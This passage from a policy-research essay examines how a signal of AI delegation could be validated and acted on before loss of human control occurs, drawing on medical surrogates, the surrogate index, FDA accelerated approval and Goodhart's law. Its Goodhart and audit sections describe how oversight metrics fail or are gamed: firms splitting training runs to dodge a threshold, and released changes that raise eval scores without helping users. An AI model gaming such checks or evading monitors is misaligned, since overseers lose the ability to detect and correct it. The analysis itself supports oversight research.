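Here ρ<sub>S</sub> measures how similar the signal is among units with the same supplier, from 0 (no more alike than other units) to 1 (identical). ρ<sub>u</sub> measures this similarity for the part of the outcome that the signal does not predict.

In a hypothetical case, four suppliers serve 10 units each, with ρ<sub>S</sub> = 0.8 and ρ<sub>u</sub> = 0.5. The factor is 1 + 9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4.6, so the 40 units contain about as much information as 40 / 4.6 ≈ 9 independent ones. The interval around a correlation of 0.8 would then run roughly from 0.29 to 0.96, almost as wide as with 8 independent sectors. The correction would be unreliable, because researchers would have to estimate it from only four suppliers.

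Dividing the economy into smaller sectors would not help much, since it would mostly add more customers of the same suppliers. Measuring each sector every month would not help much either if delegation changed mainly when a new model came out. And if every sector used the same model, comparing sectors could not reveal a loss of skill that the model caused equally in all of them.

Randomising the rule avoids much of this problem. If researchers randomly assign the rule to the same share of each supplier's customers, similarities between those customers add little error to the estimate of its effect. Researchers would still need several suppliers to find out whether the effect depends on the model.

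### Warning signs of financial crises

Economists have a similar shortage of cases when they look for warning signs of banking crises. But they can use records from many countries over more than a century, and they can check whether an indicator such as rapid credit growth was high in the years before each crisis. These invented figures cover 1,000 country-years, meaning one country observed for one year:

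| | Crisis followed | No crisis followed |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator high | 30 | 192 |
| Indicator low | 10 | 768 |

The indicator gave a warning before 30 of the 40 crises (75%) and a false alarm in 192 of the 960 other years (20%). Because crises are rare, only 14% of its warnings preceded one. The indicator could still be useful, since the risk after a low reading was about 1%. A fair test would choose the cut-off for "high" using earlier decades and check it on later ones. Crises can also spread between countries, as in 2008, so economists must allow for the possibility that the 40 crises came from far fewer independent episodes.

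This method tests forecasts, not treatment effects, so it cannot show whether restricting credit would prevent a crisis. Researchers could use it to test whether delegation rises in software before it rises in other sectors.

For loss of human control, the "crisis followed" column is empty, so researchers cannot calculate what share of cases a signal would catch. They also cannot be sure of its false-alarm rate, because a high reading today might precede a loss of control many years from now. In the meantime, they could test the signal on smaller events, such as outages in which a firm's staff failed to restore a service by hand. If regulators required firms to report such outages and how much of the work AI had been doing, researchers could begin to fill in a table like this one for individual sectors.

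## Carrying a result from one sector to the whole economy

Suppose researchers gathered enough data from drills and outages in software companies to show that a signal predicts whether staff can still work without AI. They would then have to decide whether the result applied to banks and hospitals, let alone the whole economy. Doctors face a similar decision when they want to use an established surrogate for a new disease or class of drug.

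### Context of use in medicine

Fleming (2023), in *Biomarkers and Replacement Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, warns that no measure is a generic surrogate for a disease, so each new context of use needs its own justification.

Progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies, is a much better surrogate for overall survival in some cancers than in others. *Assessment of Progression-Free Survival as a Surrogate End Point of Overall Survival* examined first treatments for ovarian cancer. Among individual patients, the rank correlation between progression-free and overall survival was 0.885, but the trial-level R² was only 0.24 (95% interval 0 to 0.59). In advanced prostate cancer, *Radiographic progression-free survival as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival* reported a trial-level R² of 0.78 (0.53 to 0.90) from ten trials that used scans to detect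 progression. The intervals overlap slightly, but applying the prostate result to ovarian cancer would have greatly overstated the measure's reliability there.

Whether a surrogate is valid can also depend on the class of drug. *Timing and extent of response in colorectal cancer* describes an analysis of 25 trials of one type of chemotherapy, in which tumour shrinkage was a valid but weak surrogate for survival. Halving the odds that a tumour failed to shrink would have reduced the odds of death by only 6%. Across all drug classes, tumour shrinkage was not an acceptable surrogate.

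Poad, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Validity of Surrogate Endpoints in Sub Groups of Metastatic Colorectal Cancer*, measured how much a surrogate's predictive accuracy depends on the drug class. They used effects on tumour shrinkage to predict effects on progression. The variance around the regression line was 0.19 for all treatments together, but 0.03 for one class of targeted drug given with chemotherapy. If the line predicted a 30% reduction in the rate of progression or death, the range around that prediction would run from a 70% reduction to a 64% increase with a variance of 0.19, and from a 50% reduction to a 2% reduction with a variance of 0.03. Progression-free survival, by contrast, predicted overall survival well in most of the classes with enough data.

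### The assumption that new cases resemble old ones

Anyone who applies a surrogate to a new case assumes that it comes from the same population as the old ones. Write θ<sub>*i*</sub> = (τ<sub>S,*i*</sub>, τ<sub>Y,*i*</sub>) for the effects of intervention *i* on the marker and the outcome. The assumption is then

θ<sub>1</sub>, …, θ<sub>*n*</sub>, θ<sub>new</sub> are independent draws from one distribution *P*

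Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption in his paper. Companies try to satisfy it by choosing past cases carefully. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix selected 123 past experiments because they resembled the future experiments that a new metric would be used to judge.

Even within one company, a surrogate can be valid for only a narrow range of cases. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms. The participants generally agreed that a surrogate learned from one class of experiment works only for that class. A surrogate based on changes to notifications could be very misleading for changes to how a site ranks its content, and could go out of date as the notifications changed.

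A less strict approach lets the relationship differ between classes but assumes that the classes have something in common. *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* applies it to five classes of colorectal cancer treatment. In a simple version for delegation, the slope that links marker and outcome in sector *c* is

λ<sub>*c*</sub> = λ + *v*<sub>*c*</sub>, where *v*<sub>*c*</sub> has variance ω²

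If ω is small, a result from software is a good guide to accounting. But researchers who have studied only software cannot estimate how much the slope varies between sectors, because they have only one slope. Studying another thousand software companies would not help them estimate this variation, but even rough results from several other sectors would.

### The surrogate index

Economists have a method for carrying results from one group of people to another. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2019) combines several short-term measures into one prediction of a long-term outcome. It uses two samples. The experimental sample (*E*) records who received the treatment and the short-term measures, but not the long-term outcome. The observational sample (*O*) records the short-term measures and the long-term outcome, but not the treatment.

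Let *S* now stand for all the short-term measures, *X* for characteristics that people had before treatment, and *G* for the sample a person belongs to. The surrogate index is the average outcome in the observational sample among people with the same measures and characteristics:

μ(*s*, *x*) = *E*[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*, *G* = *O*]

Researchers calculate this index for everyone in the experiment and compare the treated and untreated groups. In a linear model, they can get the predicted effect by multiplying the effect on each measure by that measure's weight and adding the results. In an invented example, a training rule raises reviewers' catch rate by 10 points and their manual practice by 3 hours a month. If the weights estimated from older data are 0.3 for each point of catch rate and 2 for each monthly hour of practice, the predicted gain in the drill score five years later is 10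 × 0.3 + 3 × 2 = 9 points.

The method also needs two assumptions that randomisation does not guarantee.

- **Surrogacy:** *Z* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*, *G* = *E*. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". This is the decisive Prentice criterion, applied to a set of measures: for someone who knows a person's measures and characteristics, knowing the treatment does not help predict the outcome.
- **Comparability:** *G* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*. People with the same short-term measures and characteristics have the same distribution of outcomes in both samples. The observational sample must also include people like everyone in the experiment.

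Using several measures makes surrogacy more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of a clickbait advertisement, which attracts clicks without interesting anyone in the product. Clicks alone would make it look successful, but the time people then spent on the seller's website would help reveal the problem. But researchers cannot test either assumption with the two samples alone, because neither contains both the treatment and the outcome.

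### The California job-training test

Athey and colleagues tested the index on Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a 1980s California programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, 4,405 people were in the treatment group and 1,040 in the control group. Over nine years, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to recover this figure, using 13,725 people from three other places as the observational sample.

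| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (points) | Prediction from the index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After six quarters, the index was close to the nine-year result. The average effect up to that point was almost twice the nine-year result, because the benefit later faded. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) reanalysed the experiment and found that adding earnings and welfare receipt to the employment data brought the prediction closer to the true effect.

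The result is impressive, but the researchers knew six quarters were enough only because they already had the nine-year data. After one quarter, the index would have missed most of the benefit. The nine-year average also includes the first six quarters, so the index was partly predicting data it already contained.

The comparability assumption failed its own test. With six quarters of data, people in Riverside worked about 1.1 points less over the nine years than similar people elsewhere, a difference of three standard errors. The prediction could survive this because a difference that is the same for treated and untreated people cancels out when researchers compare the two groups. A difference in slope does not cancel. If a measure has weight γ<sub>O</sub> in the old setting and γ<sub>E</sub> in the new one, then

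true effect − predicted effect = (γ<sub>E</sub> − γ<sub>O</sub>) × τ<sub>S</sub>

The result depended mostly on the surrogacy and comparability assumptions. Without assuming surrogacy, the six-quarter data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Without assuming comparability, the range was from a 7.6-point fall to a 19.4-point rise.

### Later tests

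*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) uses data from Job Corps, a training programme for disadvantaged young Americans. Hung and Chen split the participants into two samples at random, so the samples were comparable. The programme raised weekly earnings in the fourth year by $15.30. The standard index, based on employment and earnings in the second and third years, predicted a rise of only $7.05.

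They think the index failed because of differences in ability that the data did not record. People in training earn less at first because they are not working, but people with fewer skills also earn less, and the two groups looked the same in the index. Similarly, an oversight rule that gave staff time to practise could look bad because they would get less work done at first.

Hung and Chen adjusted for ability indirectly, using whether participants had a high school equivalency certificate and whether English was their first language. Their estimate of $16.43 was much closer to the truth, but its 95% interval ran from about $1 to $32. Their method still assumes that the treatment affects the outcome only through the short-term measures, so it could not correct for a sign-off rule that used up experts' time in ways nobody measured.

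In the largest test, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used a surrogate index based on 14 days of data to predict 63-day results in 200 Netflix experiments with 1,098 test versions. The predictions and actual results agreed on statistical significance about 95% of the time, compared with about 79% for always predicting "no significant effect." The index identified 65% of the versions with a significant benefit at 63 days, and it never recommended launching one that turned out to be significantly harmful.

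Netflix predicted an outcome from earlier measurements of the same outcome, in experiments that all concerned personalisation. Sigerson and colleagues report that short- and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs on online platforms, but that they do so more often when a change affects the quality of content. For example, Facebook removed some quality controls from its ranking system for a random group of users. These users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Weakening human review could follow the same pattern if the savings came immediately and the loss of skill came later.

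### Applying the two assumptions to a leading sector

Nobody has applied the surrogate index to delegation. In the simplest application, software companies would be the observational sample, because researchers will see their long-term results first. Hospitals or banks would be the experimental sample. The measures could include reviewers' catch rates and the share of decisions that take effect without approval, and the outcome could be a firm's drill score five years later.

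Surrogacy would be easier to defend with several measures than with one. But as Sigerson and colleagues point out, a permanent change goes on affecting people after researchers have taken the short-term measurements. A sign-off rule might do no harm in its first six months but discourage experienced staff from staying for five years. Researchers could check for this by tracking the effects of a few randomised rules for the full five years.

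Comparability is harder to defend. In a hypothetical case, each 10-point rise in the share of decisions made without approval lowers the later drill score by 2 points in software and by 6 in hospitals. A 20-point rise in hospitals would then lower the score by 12 points, but the software data would predict a fall of only 4. The two sectors may also overlap too little, since few software companies may still resemble a hospital that has barely begun to use AI.

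Athey and colleagues note that additional assumptions are necessary when the two samples have different units, such as individuals and postal areas. Moving from software companies to the whole economy also changes the unit, so researchers would need a separate argument for how losses of control in many firms add up.

### How later sectors differ from software

Automated tests can check much of a programmer's work, so a company can have people review fewer code changes without necessarily letting more errors through. No equivalent test exists for a judge's ruling or a social worker's decision, so the same fall in human review could be much more dangerous in those fields. Results from software may also make the danger look smaller than it is, because a company whose tests catch most mistakes relies less on its reviewers' skill.

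Changes to software are also relatively easy to undo. Companies keep old versions of their code and can often restore one within minutes. A surgeon cannot undo the wrong operation, and by the time a bank corrects a loan refusal, the applicant may have lost a house. Some software errors are hard to undo too, such as leaking private data or sending money to the wrong account. Researchers might get a fairer comparison between sectors by studying only software changes with permanent effects.

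Sectors that adopt AI later will use better models. This could weaken the signal, because a share of unreviewed work that was reckless with an early model might be safe with a more reliable one. It could also worsen the loss of skill, since staff get less practice when the AI system rarely fails. In cancer research, a new generation of treatment does not necessarily make a surrogate less useful. *Surrogacy of intermediate endpoints for overall survival in randomized controlled trials* compared soft tissue sarcoma trials published before and after 2012, when a new drug arrived. The R² between progression-free and overall survival was 0.46 before and 0.59 after, but the intervals were wide enough to allow a change in either direction.

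Rules will also differ between sectors. A hospital may need a licensed doctor's signature for work that a software company could do without any sign-off. This requirement could slow delegation, or hide it if doctors kept signing without reading what they signed. Kulveit and colleagues add that governments tax and regulate human labour heavily but place few comparable costs on AI systems, which gives firms another reason to replace people. The size of that incentive will vary with each sector's labour costs and regulations.

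### Losses that reinforce each other

The surrogate index assumes no spillovers, but sectors affect one another. If students expect AI to take over accounting, for instance, they may stop training as accountants before it does. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment and expect it to speed up automation, because firms then have fewer people to hire.

Kulveit and colleagues' larger argument is that the economy, culture and the state may fail to correct one another. Governments can restrain companies, and voters can restrain governments, but influence between systems can also work against people, as when tobacco companies used their wealth to shape both laws and public attitudes. Using one system to repair another can also move the problem from one to the other. If a government regulates culture to protect people from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what citizens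 see and hear, which may make it harder for them to hold the government to account. Finally, the incentives to replace people apply to each system separately, so people may lose influence over all three at once.

A simple invented model shows why this matters for measurement. Suppose AI directly costs people *a* points of influence over the economy and the same over the state. Each point lost in one system then costs a further *b* points in the other. If *L* is the total loss in each system, then

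*L* = *a* + *bL*, so *L* = *a* / (1 − *b*)

| Effect of each system on the other (*b*) | Total loss in each system when *a* = 10 |
|---|---|
| −0.5 (they correct each other) | 6.7 |
| 0 (no effect) | 10 |
| 0.5 (they reinforce each other) | 20 |
| 0.8 (they strongly reinforce each other) | 50 |

A study within one sector could at best estimate *a*. The total depends just as much on *b*, and Kulveit and colleagues support a positive *b* with historical examples, not measurements. Critics who expect people to notice the problem and resist in effect argue that *b* is small or negative. Researchers could begin to estimate *b* by checking whether an industry's lobbying becomes more successful as it employs fewer people.

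### Why a leading sector may still be informative

Many sectors buy AI systems from the same few companies. If programmers accept a model's work because it sounds confident, accountants may well do the same. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing and retrain it quickly, whereas a human expert takes years to train. A method of delegation that works in software could therefore spread faster than earlier technologies did. Competition between firms also tends to speed adoption.

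These are good reasons to expect delegation to spread from software to other sectors, but weaker reasons to expect it to have the same consequences there. Also, results from sectors that use the same model are not independent evidence.

GAIN is somewhat encouraging because data from three places predicted the result in a fourth that had different people and put more emphasis on finding a job quickly. To decide which comparisons are reasonable, Sigerson and colleagues suggest grouping experiments by the mechanism they affect. By that standard, a finding that reviewers miss more errors when they have less time per decision should carry over fairly well from code to insurance claims, because it depends on human attention. A finding about how much damage the missed errors do probably would not carry over well.

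### Testing the lead time in advance

Researchers could test whether software leads other sectors without waiting for a loss of control. They would choose a signal, such as the share of decisions on a fixed list that take effect without a person's approval, and a threshold, such as 25%. When software crossed the threshold, they would publish the order in which they expected other sectors to cross it, the expected delay for each, and the error they would tolerate. They would also need to state in advance how they would count a sector where the law forbids crossing the threshold.

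Publishing first matters because there are many possible signals and thresholds. Suppose a worthless signal has a 4% chance of passing the test. If researchers tried 20 such signals independently, they would have about a 56% chance of finding at least one that passed.

In this hypothetical test, the researchers allow an error of six months either way. They also make a comparison forecast for each sector by extending its recent trend.

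| Sector | Forecast from software (months) | Forecast from the sector's own trend (months) | Actual delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Accounting | 15 | 17 | 18 |
| Insurance claims | 21 | 18 | 16 |
| Legal drafting | 30 | 40 | 33 |
| Hospital administration | 42 | 60 | Not crossed by month 48 |

The software forecast got the order right except for accounting and insurance, which it reversed. Five sectors can cross in 120 orders, and only five are at least as close to the forecast as the actual order, so a random guess would do this well about 4% of the time. Four of the five delays were also within six months of the forecast.

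But a random guess is a weak baseline, since most people would expect hospitals to be slower than customer support. For the four sectors that crossed, the software forecast was off by an average of 3.3 months, and forecasts from the sectors' own trends were off by 2.8. The software figure added little to each sector's own data. This could easily happen in a real test. Sigerson and colleagues report that an early measurement of the outcome itself is often hard to improve on.

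The signal could also fail by giving no warning. If a new model pushed every sector over the threshold in the same quarter, software would correlate closely with the rest of the economy but would not lead it. The lag between software and other sectors might also shrink with each generation of models, so researchers would need to repeat the test instead of relying on an old estimate.

The published forecast should include reviewers' catch rates and drill scores as well as the amount of delegation, because the software figure could be a poor predictor of lost control even if it predicts adoption well.

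## Acting on a signal that is not yet validated

Testing whether software leads other sectors could take four years or more, and governments and companies will have to make decisions about delegation in the meantime. Drug regulators have a similar problem when a treatment for a deadly disease improves a marker but nobody yet knows whether the treatment helps patients live longer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had rules for such cases since 1992.

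### Accelerated approval

For ordinary approval, the FDA accepts validated surrogates such as LDL cholesterol. It can also grant accelerated approval based on a weaker surrogate that it considers "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) traces this option to the HIV crisis, when strict trial requirements delayed patients' access to new drugs.

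FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), a draft guidance, sets out the terms for accelerated approval. The drug must treat a serious condition and meet a need that existing treatments do not. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to verify the benefit. By the date of approval, the FDA must specify conditions for that trial, which may include a target completion date. The company reports its progress about every 180 days, the FDA publishes the information, and the drug's label describes the uncertainty about the benefit. The FDA can withdraw approval through a faster procedure if the company neglects the trial or the trial fails to verify the benefit.

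The agency acknowledges that some patients will face the risks of a drug that turns out not to help them. The early trials are often small or short, so they may also miss rare or delayed harms.

"Reasonably likely" leaves a lot of room for judgement. In 2016 the FDA considered Exondys 51, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease in which the body makes almost none of the muscle protein dystrophin. Key staff thought a treatment would have to raise dystrophin to at least 10% of normal to be reasonably likely to help. The drug achieved less than 1%, but the agency approved it anyway. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the company has still not produced confirmatory data.

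### How often trials confirmed a benefit

Cancer drugs have the best-documented record. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* followed 167 uses that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, 61% had full approval, 19% had been withdrawn and 20% were undecided. The median time was 3.1 years to full approval and 3.8 years to withdrawal.

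A drug can receive full approval without evidence that it helps patients live longer or better. Advisory Board (2024) summarises a study of 46 uses approved between 2013 and 2017. The FDA had converted 63% of them to full approval, but only 43% had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials. Some conversions relied on another surrogate. According to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, the same researchers found seven drugs that the FDA had fully approved because they shrank tumours. One of the researchers warned that it is harder to make companies finish further trials after conversion.

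*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* gives the most recent count, which covers 90 uses approved between 2012 and 2020. The FDA considered the benefit verified for 51, but only 27 of the 90 had evidence of longer survival. There was no such evidence for 30, and the answer was unknown for 33. Some of these drugs may extend life even though no trial has shown it. Patients in a control group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which makes the difference in survival look smaller.

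Early access has also done a lot of good. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that accelerated approval of cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each.

Negative results from confirmatory trials can take years to appear. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be 'cautionary sign'* (2025) describes four cancer uses that were eventually withdrawn, for which negative confirmatory results took between 12 and 113 months to be published. The liver drug Ocaliva received accelerated approval in 2016, and its confirmatory trials failed to show a benefit in 2024. It stayed on the market until 2025, when the FDA identified further safety problems and asked the manufacturer to withdraw it.

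The timing of the confirmatory trial affects how quickly an accelerated approval becomes a full one. Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports FDA data on cancer drugs. Conversion took an average of three years if the trial was already running at the time of approval, and 4.9 years if it started later. Part of the gap is due to the head start, but a head start still shortens the time patients spend taking an unproven drug.

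### Recent rule changes

Congress tightened the rules in late 2022, after federal inspectors found that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had missed their original completion dates. The FDA can now require that the confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Its draft guidance, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), explains how it would apply this power. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues' summary, the trial needs a realistic completion date, evidence of progress and at least some enrolled patients. As of May 2026, the agency had not finalised its broader 2024 guidance (Clinical Leader, 2026).

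Withdrawals have become more common. The FDA withdrew six cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021 and has withdrawn 25 since then. The contested withdrawal of Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, took 30 months. Under the new procedure, the contested withdrawal of the cancer drug Pepaxto took seven months.

In 2026 the FDA moved towards more flexible requirements in other areas. It issued draft guidance on approving individualised therapies for diseases so rare that randomised trials are not feasible. RAPS's *Høeg touts FDA efforts to speed rare disease drugs to market* reports that the agency will now accept a single well-designed trial for any product. Jensen's (2026) *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* reports that in October the agency announced a plan to "reimagine" how it regulates treatments for rare diseases.

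Most cancer drugs approved on the basis of surrogates are not required to undergo a confirmatory trial. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study of 385 cancer approvals from 2006 to 2025. Only slightly more than a quarter were accelerated approvals, which require a confirmatory trial. Most were regular approvals based on surrogates. The surrogates have also become weaker. The share of approvals based mainly on tumour shrinkage rose from 10% in 2006–2010 to 42.6% in 2021–2025, while the share based on survival fell from 40% to 18.7%.

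### Provisional use of a delegation signal

A government could adopt a sector signal on similar terms: it could use the signal before validation but be required to test it by a set date. The conditions below are a proposal.

| Accelerated approval | Provisional use of a sector signal |
|---|---|
| A serious condition without adequate treatment | Only decisions where waiting could make delegation hard to reverse |
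| A surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict benefit | A plausible mechanism, data from firms that link the signal to drill scores, and a threshold chosen in advance |
| A confirmatory trial with a target date | A randomised test that is running before the rule takes effect, with a published end date |
| Progress reports every 180 days | The same |
| A label that describes the uncertainty | A warning beside every published figure that nobody has validated it |
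| Faster withdrawal if the trial fails | A rule that expires on the end date unless the test supports it |

The test has to start early because the comparison group may disappear. Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that fewer patients join a trial once they can get the drug outside the trial. If a regulator imposed an oversight rule on every firm at once, no firms would be left to compare them with.

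Automatic expiry is stricter than the medical arrangement, which leaves a drug on the market until someone withdraws it. FDA's *Project Confirm* explains that a drug can sometimes keep its accelerated approval after a failed confirmatory trial while the company completes another. That may be reasonable when patients have no other treatment. But an oversight rule kept in force after failing its test would continue to use reviewers' time and might give the public false confidence.

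A provisional signal also shouldn't override direct evidence. The FDA's advisers voted against ordinary approval of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, because its clinical results were inadequate. In 2021 the agency granted it accelerated approval instead, because the drug cleared protein deposits from the brain. A regulator would make the same mistake if it kept an oversight rule because the share of decisions with human approval had risen, even though drills showed that the rule did not help.

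The analogy fails for control of the whole economy, because no trial can measure it. The FDA says companies should not receive accelerated approval if an adequate confirmatory trial would be infeasible, so by that standard a signal of economy-wide loss of control would not qualify. A signal of whether firms can still work without AI could qualify, since researchers can test that with drills.

### The dispute over waiting

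Some people argue that waiting for validation means waiting until control is lost. Moon and Boudreaux cite theories in which people who give up enough decisions lose the skills, institutions or political standing to take them back. They add that no single step may look catastrophic, so there might never be an obvious moment to act. The history of HIV and cancer drugs gives this argument some support, because many patients would have died if they had to wait for confirmatory trials of effective drugs to end.

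Others argue that acting on a poor signal can cause harm and give false assurance. The heart-rhythm drugs killed patients while improving their marker, and the hypothetical sign-off rule increased human review but let more errors through. A company could also lay off its backup staff because a signal stayed low.

The risk of waiting for validation depends on when the danger would arrive. Suppose there is a 5% chance of losing control of AI within the next ten years, spread evenly over that period. Waiting for a three-year validation study would leave people unprotected against 1.5 of those 5 percentage points. The results would usually come too late if most of the risk fell within the first three years, but waiting would add little risk if the danger were decades away.

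### How much an alarm justifies

More invented numbers help show when acting is worthwhile. Suppose the outcome has a 5% chance, and the signal gives an alarm in 80% of the cases where it would happen and in 20% of the cases where it would not. Out of 1,000 economies like this one, 50 would lose control and 40 of those would have an alarm. Of the other 950, 190 would have a false alarm. The chance of the outcome after an alarm is therefore

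40 / (40 + 190) ≈ 17%

A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the probability of the outcome multiplied by the loss the precaution would avert. An alarm would therefore justify a precaution that costs 5% of the loss it averts, as regular drills and a small trained backup staff might. It would not justify one that costs a third of that loss, as a ban on AI in several industries might.

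Without an alarm, the chance of the outcome is 10 in 770, or about 1.3%, so precautions that cost less than 1.3% of the loss they avert are worth taking with or without an alarm. The signal should change the decision only for precautions that cost between 1.3% and 17% of that loss.

People who propose a signal before validation do not know how accurate it is, so the next table keeps the chance at 5% and varies the accuracy.

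| True cases with an alarm | False alarms | Chance after an alarm | Chance without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 46% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 20% | 17% | 1.3% |
| 60% | 40% | 7% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% | 5% |

Only an alarm from the best of these signals would justify the expensive precaution. The last signal is worthless because its alarm leaves the chance unchanged at 5%. A precaution that costs 2% of the loss would be worthwhile after an alarm from any of the four signals, including the last.

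Better validation would not settle every disagreement about the expensive precaution, because two people who agree on the signal's accuracy may still disagree about how likely the outcome was before the alarm. If the outcome had a 1% chance instead of 5%, an alarm from the original signal raises it to only about 4%. If it had a 20% chance, an alarm raises it to 50%.

These calculations also assume that the precaution works. The sign-off rule made control worse, so it would not be worth adopting however likely the outcome was. A signal can be accurate enough to justify acting without showing which action would help.

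False assurance can also outweigh the benefit of the warnings. Suppose that existing safeguards, such as trained backup staff, would save 25 of the 50 economies that are heading for a loss of control. With a signal, governments strengthen the safeguards after an alarm, which saves three quarters of the endangered economies where the alarm is raised. Where there is no alarm, they let the safeguards lapse, and none of the endangered economies are saved. If the signal detects 80% of true cases, governments save 30 economies, five more than without it. If it detects only 60%, they save 22 or 23. On these assumptions, the signal has to detect at least two thirds of true cases for governments to save as many economies as they would without it.

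If governments instead kept the existing safeguards when there was no alarm, even the 60% signal would save 32 or 33. This is a good reason to let an unvalidated signal add precautions but not remove them. This policy costs more because governments must keep paying for safeguards in economies that turn out not to need them.

### How pressure on a measure changes it

A signal may become less accurate once people act on it. According to Goodhart's law, a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The delegation examples here are hypothetical.

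Regressional failure comes from noise, because selecting for a high score also selects for good luck. Suppose firms average 60% in a seeded-flaw test, and half of the variance in their scores is due to chance. If the scores are normally distributed, firms that score 80% will have a true catch rate of about 70% on average. A regulator that exempted the top scorers from inspection would overestimate their catch rates. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any imperfect measure, but a second test would give a fairer estimate for the selected firms.

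In extremal failure, selection leads to values where the old relationship no longer holds. Among firms where AI makes between 20% and 60% of decisions, a lower figure might reliably mean that people have more control. But at a firm that reports 0%, staff may be using AI tools on their own accounts, where nobody records it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the similar example of an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed to measure.

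A regulator can also break the relationship by intervening, which is causal failure. Suppose staff who exercise judgement override their AI system more often than staff who approve everything, so a regulator requires every firm to override at least 5% of recommendations. Firms where nobody exercises judgement can reach 5% by overriding recommendations at random, and the rate no longer distinguishes them from firms where staff do. The regulator would have done better to set no minimum and use the override rate to decide where to run seeded-flaw tests.

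Adversarial failure happens when other people have their own goals. If a rule counts every training run above a certain size that starts without a person's approval, a company can improve its figure by splitting one large run into ten below that size, even though its AI systems have just as much authority. The best-known example is a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

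Manheim and Garrabrant note that the damage from optimising a measure depends on how much optimisation power is applied. Companies have a stronger reason to manipulate a figure that triggers a fine than one that only triggers an unannounced drill. During the provisional period, regulators should therefore prefer to use the signal to decide where to look more closely.

### Random audits

A rule based on a signal can also prevent the collection of data that would reveal a problem. Under Schultzberg's release rule for AI products, for example, a company runs an experiment on users only when a change's eval result is neither clearly good nor clearly bad. He proves that the data from those experiments are compatible with any rate of harm, from 0 to 100%, among the changes released without an experiment.

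He then simulates a company whose rule works at first. Partway through, developers begin finding changes that raise eval scores a lot without helping users, and the largest score gains start to predict worse results. The rule is supposed to keep harmful changes to at most 10% of releases, but the share rises to 31%, or about six harmful releases per period. A statistical monitor that uses only the remaining experiments detects the problem in 1.7% of simulated runs.

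Schultzberg proposes also running experiments on some releases chosen at random. When the company audits 40% of them, the monitor detects the problem in 96% of simulation runs. Detection typically takes three and a half periods, or roughly 27 audited releases. The company then goes back to testing every change, and harmful releases over the rest of the simulation fall from 59 to 23. The audits don't delay releases, because most users get the change while a small group keeps the old version for comparison.

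A regulator could do something similar with firms. Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards only when AI makes more than 25% of a firm's important decisions without approval. The regulator would have little reason to examine firms below that line, so it might not notice if they stopped being safe. In an invented example, 5% of these firms would fail a reversal drill when the rule begins, and 20% would fail three years later. If the regulator drilled 30 of them at random each year and investigated whenever at least four failed, it would have an 88% chance of noticing the change in the third year. If the failure rate were still 5%, it would have a 6% chance of investigating unnecessarily that year.

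Audits above the line are harder to justify, because the regulator would have to leave some apparently dangerous firms without the safeguards. It could reduce the risk by delaying the safeguards for six months in a random half of the firms, and by excluding firms whose failure could spread, such as payment systems and electricity grids. But excluding those firms would leave the signal untested where an error would do the most damage.
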